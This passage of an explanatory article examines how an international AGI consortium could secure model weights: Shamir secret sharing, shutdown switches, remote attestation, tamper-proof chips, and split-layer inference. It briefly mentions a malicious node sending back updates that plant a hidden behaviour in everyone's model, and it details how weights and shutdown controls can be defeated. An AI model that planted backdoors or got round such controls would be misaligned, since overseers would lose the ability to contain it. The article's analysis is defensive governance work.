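Christopher Nguyễn of Aitomatic, one of the organisers, called the principle behind this "anti-capture", meaning that no one who joins should later lose the model because a partner changed its strategy. He wants the architecture to guarantee this, because a contract or a policy can change. Belfield's project would need the opposite guarantee, that it could stop a licensee from using the model.

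Because every node has a copy of the base model, there is little reason to steal it. The project can also admit participants that a closed consortium would probably turn away. Its list of attendees includes someone from GLM, Z.ai's model family. Four months later, US agencies accused Z.ai and other companies of distillation.

The organisers would still have to guard against a malicious node sending back changes that plant a hidden behaviour in everyone's model. They plan to review contributions, record every version and undo individual changes. The changes might also reveal something about the private data used to produce them. Participants can keep their own adapted versions private, and would have to protect any that contained secrets.

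Tapestry gives up the ability to recall the model. If a later version proved good at designing weapons, the project could stop distributing updates, but every node would still have a working copy. That danger is some way off, because in May the organisers had not yet chosen a model to start from. If they reach their goal of matching the best closed models, they will have to decide whether to keep giving the weights to everyone.

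## Intelsat for AGI: weights that two thirds of the founders must unlock

Project Tapestry gives every participant a copy of its model so that nobody can withdraw it. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, describes a coalition of democracies that would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people. Unlike Tapestry's participants, no member could open even a stored copy alone, because the coalition would encrypt the weights, give each founding country a part, and require two thirds of the founders to agree before anyone could unlock them. This is meant to stop any member from taking the model, especially the United States, which would host half the data centres.

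The plan takes its structure from Intelsat, an organisation founded to build and own a global satellite communications system. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* treats it as proof that several countries can jointly build a technology of commercial and strategic importance. But Intelsat is not a precedent for securing the weights, because its members shared all the technical information. This was conceded in an online discussion of the paper, where a reader objected that a multilateral project could hardly keep its technology from spreading. The safeguards suggested in reply were limited membership, strict security for contractors and encrypted chunks of the weights for the founders.

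### The plan and its draft treaty

The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would have 52 per cent of the equity and votes, and the other eight would share 15 per cent. The rest would go to later investors and to countries that agreed not to train frontier models themselves. Half the data centres would be in the United States and half in the other founding countries. The leaders of every founding country would have access to shutdown switches.

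A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Forethought wants this because it expects the project to move faster and to be easier for the US government to accept. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of six founders.

Forethought also wrote a draft treaty, which omits the split weights and the shutdown switches. It defines a secure model as one that nobody can steal "even as a result of state-level cyberattacks", which would not cover a government that sends troops into a data centre on its own territory. The draft also drops the requirement for six founders to agree, leaving only the two-thirds vote. Companies can buy equity but get no votes. If they bought all the 23 per cent on offer and the project counted only equity that carries votes, the United States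 would have 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5 per cent, enough to make every major decision alone, including amending the treaty.

These gaps may be oversights. Forethought calls the note a work in progress, and its author has since become more hesitant about the idea. But a consortium that adopted the current text would have no lock on the weights.

### How to split a key

A footnote in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter version of the note, suggests Shamir's Secret Sharing. This form of threshold secret sharing splits a key into parts so that a set number of them can rebuild it and fewer reveal nothing. In *How to Share a Secret* (1979), Shamir thought it ideal for "mutually suspicious individuals with conflicting interests" who have to cooperate.

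Suppose three founders want any two of them to be able to unlock a model. The method works because two points determine a straight line and one point does not. The arithmetic is modulo a prime number, here 17, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 17.

1. The key is 11. The software picks a random slope, say 5, which gives the line *y* = 11 + 5*x*.
2. At *x* = 1, 2 and 3, the line has the values 16, 21 and 26. Modulo 17, these become 16, 4 and 9.
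3. Founder A receives 16, founder B receives 4 and founder C receives 9.
4. To rebuild the key, A and B subtract their shares: 4 − 16 = −12, which is 5 modulo 17. That is the slope. Going back one step from A's point gives the value at *x* = 0, which is 16 − 5 = 11.

A learns nothing about the key from its share alone. The share could come from a key of 0 and a slope of 16, or from a key of 1 and a slope of 15. Each of the 17 possible keys fits the share with exactly one slope, and every slope was equally likely.

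For six of nine, the software replaces the line with a curve that has five random coefficients:

*q*(*x*) = *K* + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + *a*₃*x*³ + *a*₄*x*⁴ + *a*₅*x*⁵ (mod *p*)

*K* is the key and *p* is a prime larger than any possible key. The founders receive *q*(1) to *q*(9). Any six points determine the curve, while five points are compatible with every possible key. If founders 1 to 6 cooperate, they get the key from

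*K* = 6*q*(1) − 15*q*(2) + 20*q*(3) − 15*q*(4) + 6*q*(5) − *q*(6) (mod *p*)

Other groups of six use different multipliers. Enforcing the same rule with padlocks on a safe would take 126 locks, and each founder would need 56 keys.

Each share in Shamir's method is as long as the secret, so splitting a two-terabyte model would produce 18 terabytes of shares, and the founders would have to send 12 terabytes to rebuild it. Encrypting the file with a 256-bit key and splitting only the key is far easier, because each share is then about 32 bytes long. *Secret Sharing Made Short* (Krawczyk, 1993) shows how to divide the encrypted file among the founders as well, so that any six could rebuild it while each stores only a sixth, or about 333 gigabytes. Forethought's wording fits both splitting the key alone and dividing the file too. Dividing the file adds little protection against a host, because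 a data centre that runs the model needs the whole file anyway.

Whoever splits the key has access to all of it. If software in an American data centre split it, the other founders would have to trust that the software deleted the key afterwards. The founders would therefore need a cryptographic method that lets several parties create a key together without anyone ever holding all of it. A founder could also submit a false share to sabotage a launch. Krawczyk proposes signing the shares when they are made, so that the others can detect a fake. If any six of the nine shares are enough to rebuild the key, the founders could still do so with three bad shares.

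### Who could unlock the model without whom

The threshold determines who can work around whom. The five English-speaking founders already share intelligence as the Five Eyes and might well act together.

| Founders needed | Shares the project can afford to lose | Founders needed to block | Can the Five Eyes unlock alone? | Can the other eight unlock without the United States? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
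| 5 of 9 | 4 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| 6 of 9 | 3 | 4 | No, they are one short | Yes |
| 8 of 9 | 1 | 2 | No | Yes |
| 9 of 9 | 0 | 1 | No | No |

Forethought's choice of six keeps the Five Eyes from acting alone, but it doesn't match the voting rules. The United States can block any major decision because the other founders together have at most 48 per cent of the votes. The key, however, gives every founder equal weight, so six of the other eight could rebuild it and launch a model in their own data centres after the United States had voted against deployment.

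Shamir's method can fix this by giving important members extra shares. Suppose the United States had four shares, each of the other eight founders had one, and unlocking took nine. The others could not reach nine without the United States, and the United States would need five partners. But the United States could also prevent a restart in Japan or Germany, and if it lost its four shares, nobody could open the stored weights again.

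### A model that is already running

Chips need readable weights to answer a question. Six founders would have to send their shares before a model started, but the host would then have readable weights in the memory of a machine in its own building. The vote therefore protects stored copies and each new launch, but not a model that is already running.

Suppose a model has been running in Virginia for a month when the US government decides to keep it. The government doesn't need anyone's share of the key, because its engineers can copy the two terabytes of weights out of the machines' memory over a 100-gigabit-per-second internal link in under three minutes. They could instead save the rebuilt key, which would open every backup locked with it. Changing the key afterwards would protect later models but not the copies the government already had.

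This is a serious weakness because Forethought's example of a betrayal is the United States taking control of the data centres after the project has created AGI, when the model would almost certainly be running. The split key would still help if the seizure happened during a shutdown, or if thieves took only a backup.

### Shutdown switches

Once a model is running, the plan relies on shutdown switches, but Forethought does not explain how they would work. If a switch depends on a signal from abroad, the host can defeat it by unplugging a cable. Chips that stop unless they regularly receive fresh permission would be safer, since cutting the cable would stop them too. The chips would also have to wipe the weights from memory, and the other founders would have to notice the betrayal in time, because a host that had already secretly copied the weights would lose only the use of its machines.

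It is also unclear whether one founder could shut everything down alone. If so, a prime minister in a trade dispute or a hacker who stole one country's codes could stop the whole project. Requiring two or three founders to agree would reduce that risk, though it would give the host a few more minutes or hours before a shutdown.

Forethought doubts that the United States would accept the switches, and offers a milder version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. If the founders divided the chips in proportion to their equity, the United States would own about 78 per cent of them. If the other founders destroyed theirs, they would slow the next training run, but a US government that had seized the weights could still run the model on a small fraction of its own chips.

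### Restarts, lost shares and departures

If a project had 1,000 servers and each restarted once a month, it would need the key about 33 times a day. Six governments could not hold a meeting for each restart, so they would have to approve launches in advance and leave the routine work to software.

The internet's naming system already uses a similar arrangement for its root key, which is used to authenticate the directory that computers use to find websites. IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies* explains that outside representatives usually take part in four ceremonies a year, where the root key signs the keys used day to day for three months. The ceremonies take place at two secure sites, both in the United States, according to APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025). AI founders could also meet every quarter and authorise automatic launches until the next meeting. But unlocking weights carries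 a risk that signing does not, because each use puts the secret weights themselves into the host's machines, while the root key only produces signatures, which are public.

People also lose keys. Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* reports that a professional association of cryptographers voided its 2025 election because one of three trustees lost his part of the key, and all three parts were needed to count the votes. The association then changed its rule to require only two of the three. A six-of-nine project could survive three losses, but a fourth would lock every stored copy for good. Four founders could also lock the copies deliberately by destroying their shares. Each founder would presumably keep a backup of its share, which would give spies another target.

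A founder that leaves keeps its share. Shamir noted that a departing member's part is deleted only when even that member can no longer access it, which nobody else can verify. The remaining founders can instead draw a new curve through the same key and issue new shares, which do not combine with the old ones. They must also destroy enough old shares that fewer than six survive, because any six would still unlock the weights. With eight founders left, two thirds would still mean six, so the project could lose only two shares and still unlock the weights.

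### Checkpoints and backups

The plan protects the finished model, but weights exist long before training ends. Forethought's plan is to hire one or more companies to do the training, with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as examples. If a company held the key to the training checkpoints, it and any government that could give it orders would have a nearly finished model without needing the founders' vote.

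Public-key encryption would help, because it uses one key to lock a file and a different one to open it. The training chips could lock every long-term checkpoint without anyone's approval, while the founders split the key that opens them. Recent checkpoints are harder to protect this way, since the cluster must be able to load them within minutes of a crash. The cluster would have to keep a temporary key for them in protected hardware and destroy it at the end of the run.

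Evaluators and backup systems create more copies of the weights. A copy stored under any other key is outside the founders' control, so the treaty would have to forbid such copies and let inspectors from several members search for them. Forethought's draft doesn't mention checkpoints or backups.

### Releasing shares only to approved chips

The best remedy available now is to combine the split key with remote attestation, in which a chip proves what software it is running. Each founder would run a key server in its own country. When a machine started up, every server would check the chip's proof and send its share of the key, encrypted so that it could be opened only inside that machine's protected memory. The machine would rebuild the key there from six shares, and nobody outside would see it. The Weight Custody Manifest relies on a single key broker, but here no founder could release or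 block the key alone. Four founders could end a model's permission to run by refusing to renew it.

This would not slow the model much. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) cites benchmarks in which protected hardware added a delay of less than 7 per cent, though CloakLM's developers put it at 10 to 20 per cent. The hardware is on sale, but nobody seems to have built a version with nine key servers for a frontier model. The TEE.fail attack showed that a host can forge a chip's proof with less than $1,000 of equipment. For now, this arrangement would be much better at stopping a dishonest administrator than a dishonest government.

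The founders would also have to decide who approves the software. Forethought's list of major decisions does not include software approval, so the United States could approve a program by simple majority, even one with a hidden way to export the weights. Each founder's server should therefore have its own list of approved programs.

### Chips that need several governments' approval

Better hardware could make the host's physical access less useful. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting each AI chip and all its memory in a tamper-proof case. A second processor in the case would check everything that went in or out and enforce a set of rules. A group of states could control those rules and require several governments to approve a large training run.

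The case would cover several of the gaps in Forethought's plan. Weights, including checkpoints, could leave it only encrypted, and only chosen chips elsewhere could decrypt them. Opening the case would trigger a mechanism that erased its secrets and could also destroy the chip by blowing tiny fuses. The second processor could block the chip if it went too long without an update, for example three months. That is a long time to leave a stolen AGI running, so founders could shorten the period, but if it were very short, a network fault could stop the project.

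Nobody has built the full system. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early ones to compromise on security. The enclosure has to withstand attacks by a state that can practise on spare chips for years, and every founder would have to trust the factory. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers retrofitting existing chips as well as building the safeguards into new ones. A consortium that wanted this protection would have to start paying for it well before it trained its model.

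### Computing while the weights stay split

In principle, the founders never have to assemble the weights in one place. Suppose three computers each hold a random-looking number, and the three numbers add up to one weight. To add two weights split this way, each computer adds its own two parts, without telling the others anything. Multiplication usually requires the computers to exchange messages, and some other steps in a language model require many more. Homomorphic encryption avoids most of these messages by calculating directly on encrypted numbers, but it takes much more computation.

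Das, Azad and Saxena (2026), in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, reviewed 62 such systems. The largest model that anyone had run with full protection had 13 billion weights, a record that has stood since 2024. From the published results, they estimated how long larger models would take to produce a single token:

| Method | 7 to 13 billion weights (published) | 70 billion (estimate) | 405 billion (estimate) |
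|---|---|---|---|
| Two parties and a helper, not counting preparation | 23 to 38 seconds | 2 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Three parties on a fast local network | 3 minutes | 27 minutes | 2.6 hours |
| Two parties, partly with homomorphic encryption | 14 minutes | 2.3 hours | 13 hours |
| Homomorphic encryption, averaged over 32 queries at once | 52 seconds | 8 minutes | 44 minutes |

At 27 minutes per token, a 500-token answer would take more than nine days. The fastest method also needs about 1.4 terabytes of key material prepared in advance for a 70-billion-weight model. Das and colleagues estimate the overall overhead at 1,000 to 100,000 times ordinary computing.

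Security is a problem as well as speed. Of the 62 systems, 55 assume that every party follows the rules and only tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives. A government that wanted to steal the model might send false messages. Most of the systems are also designed for only two or three parties, so they do not support Forethought's six-of-nine rule.

A much more efficient approach is to give each participant some of the model's layers. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage et al., 2026) describes a system of this kind designed for large groups of volunteers. A thief could join repeatedly under false names and collect different layers each time, so the system keeps changing the weights. If *V* is the last block of weights in one set of layers and *U* the first block in the next, the system picks a random matrix *T* and replaces *V* with *VT* and *U* with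 *T*⁻¹*U*. Since *VT* × *T*⁻¹*U* = *VU*, the model's answers stay the same, but sets collected at different times no longer fit together.

Making this change every 30 seconds slowed the model by only 3 per cent. Repairing a model assembled from mismatched parts took at least 60 per cent of the text needed to train it from scratch. The tests used models with about 0.5 billion and 1 billion weights. The design also assumes that no attacker has more than a small share of the computing power, but the United States would have half of it.

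Nine governments can't easily join under false names, so they could permanently assign half the layers to American machines and half to machines elsewhere. Each token would then need a round trip across the ocean, adding half a minute or more to a 500-token answer. Each token would also send perhaps 10,000 intermediate numbers, about 20 kilobytes, out of the building. Under the half-megabit cap from the SL5 example, the whole site could handle only about three tokens a second.

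Such a split would also let either side stop the model. To let any six founders run it, the project would have to give every layer to at least four of them. On average, five founders would then hold more than 99 per cent of the model between them and might be able to retrain the rest. With a key split into shares, five shares would reveal nothing about the key.
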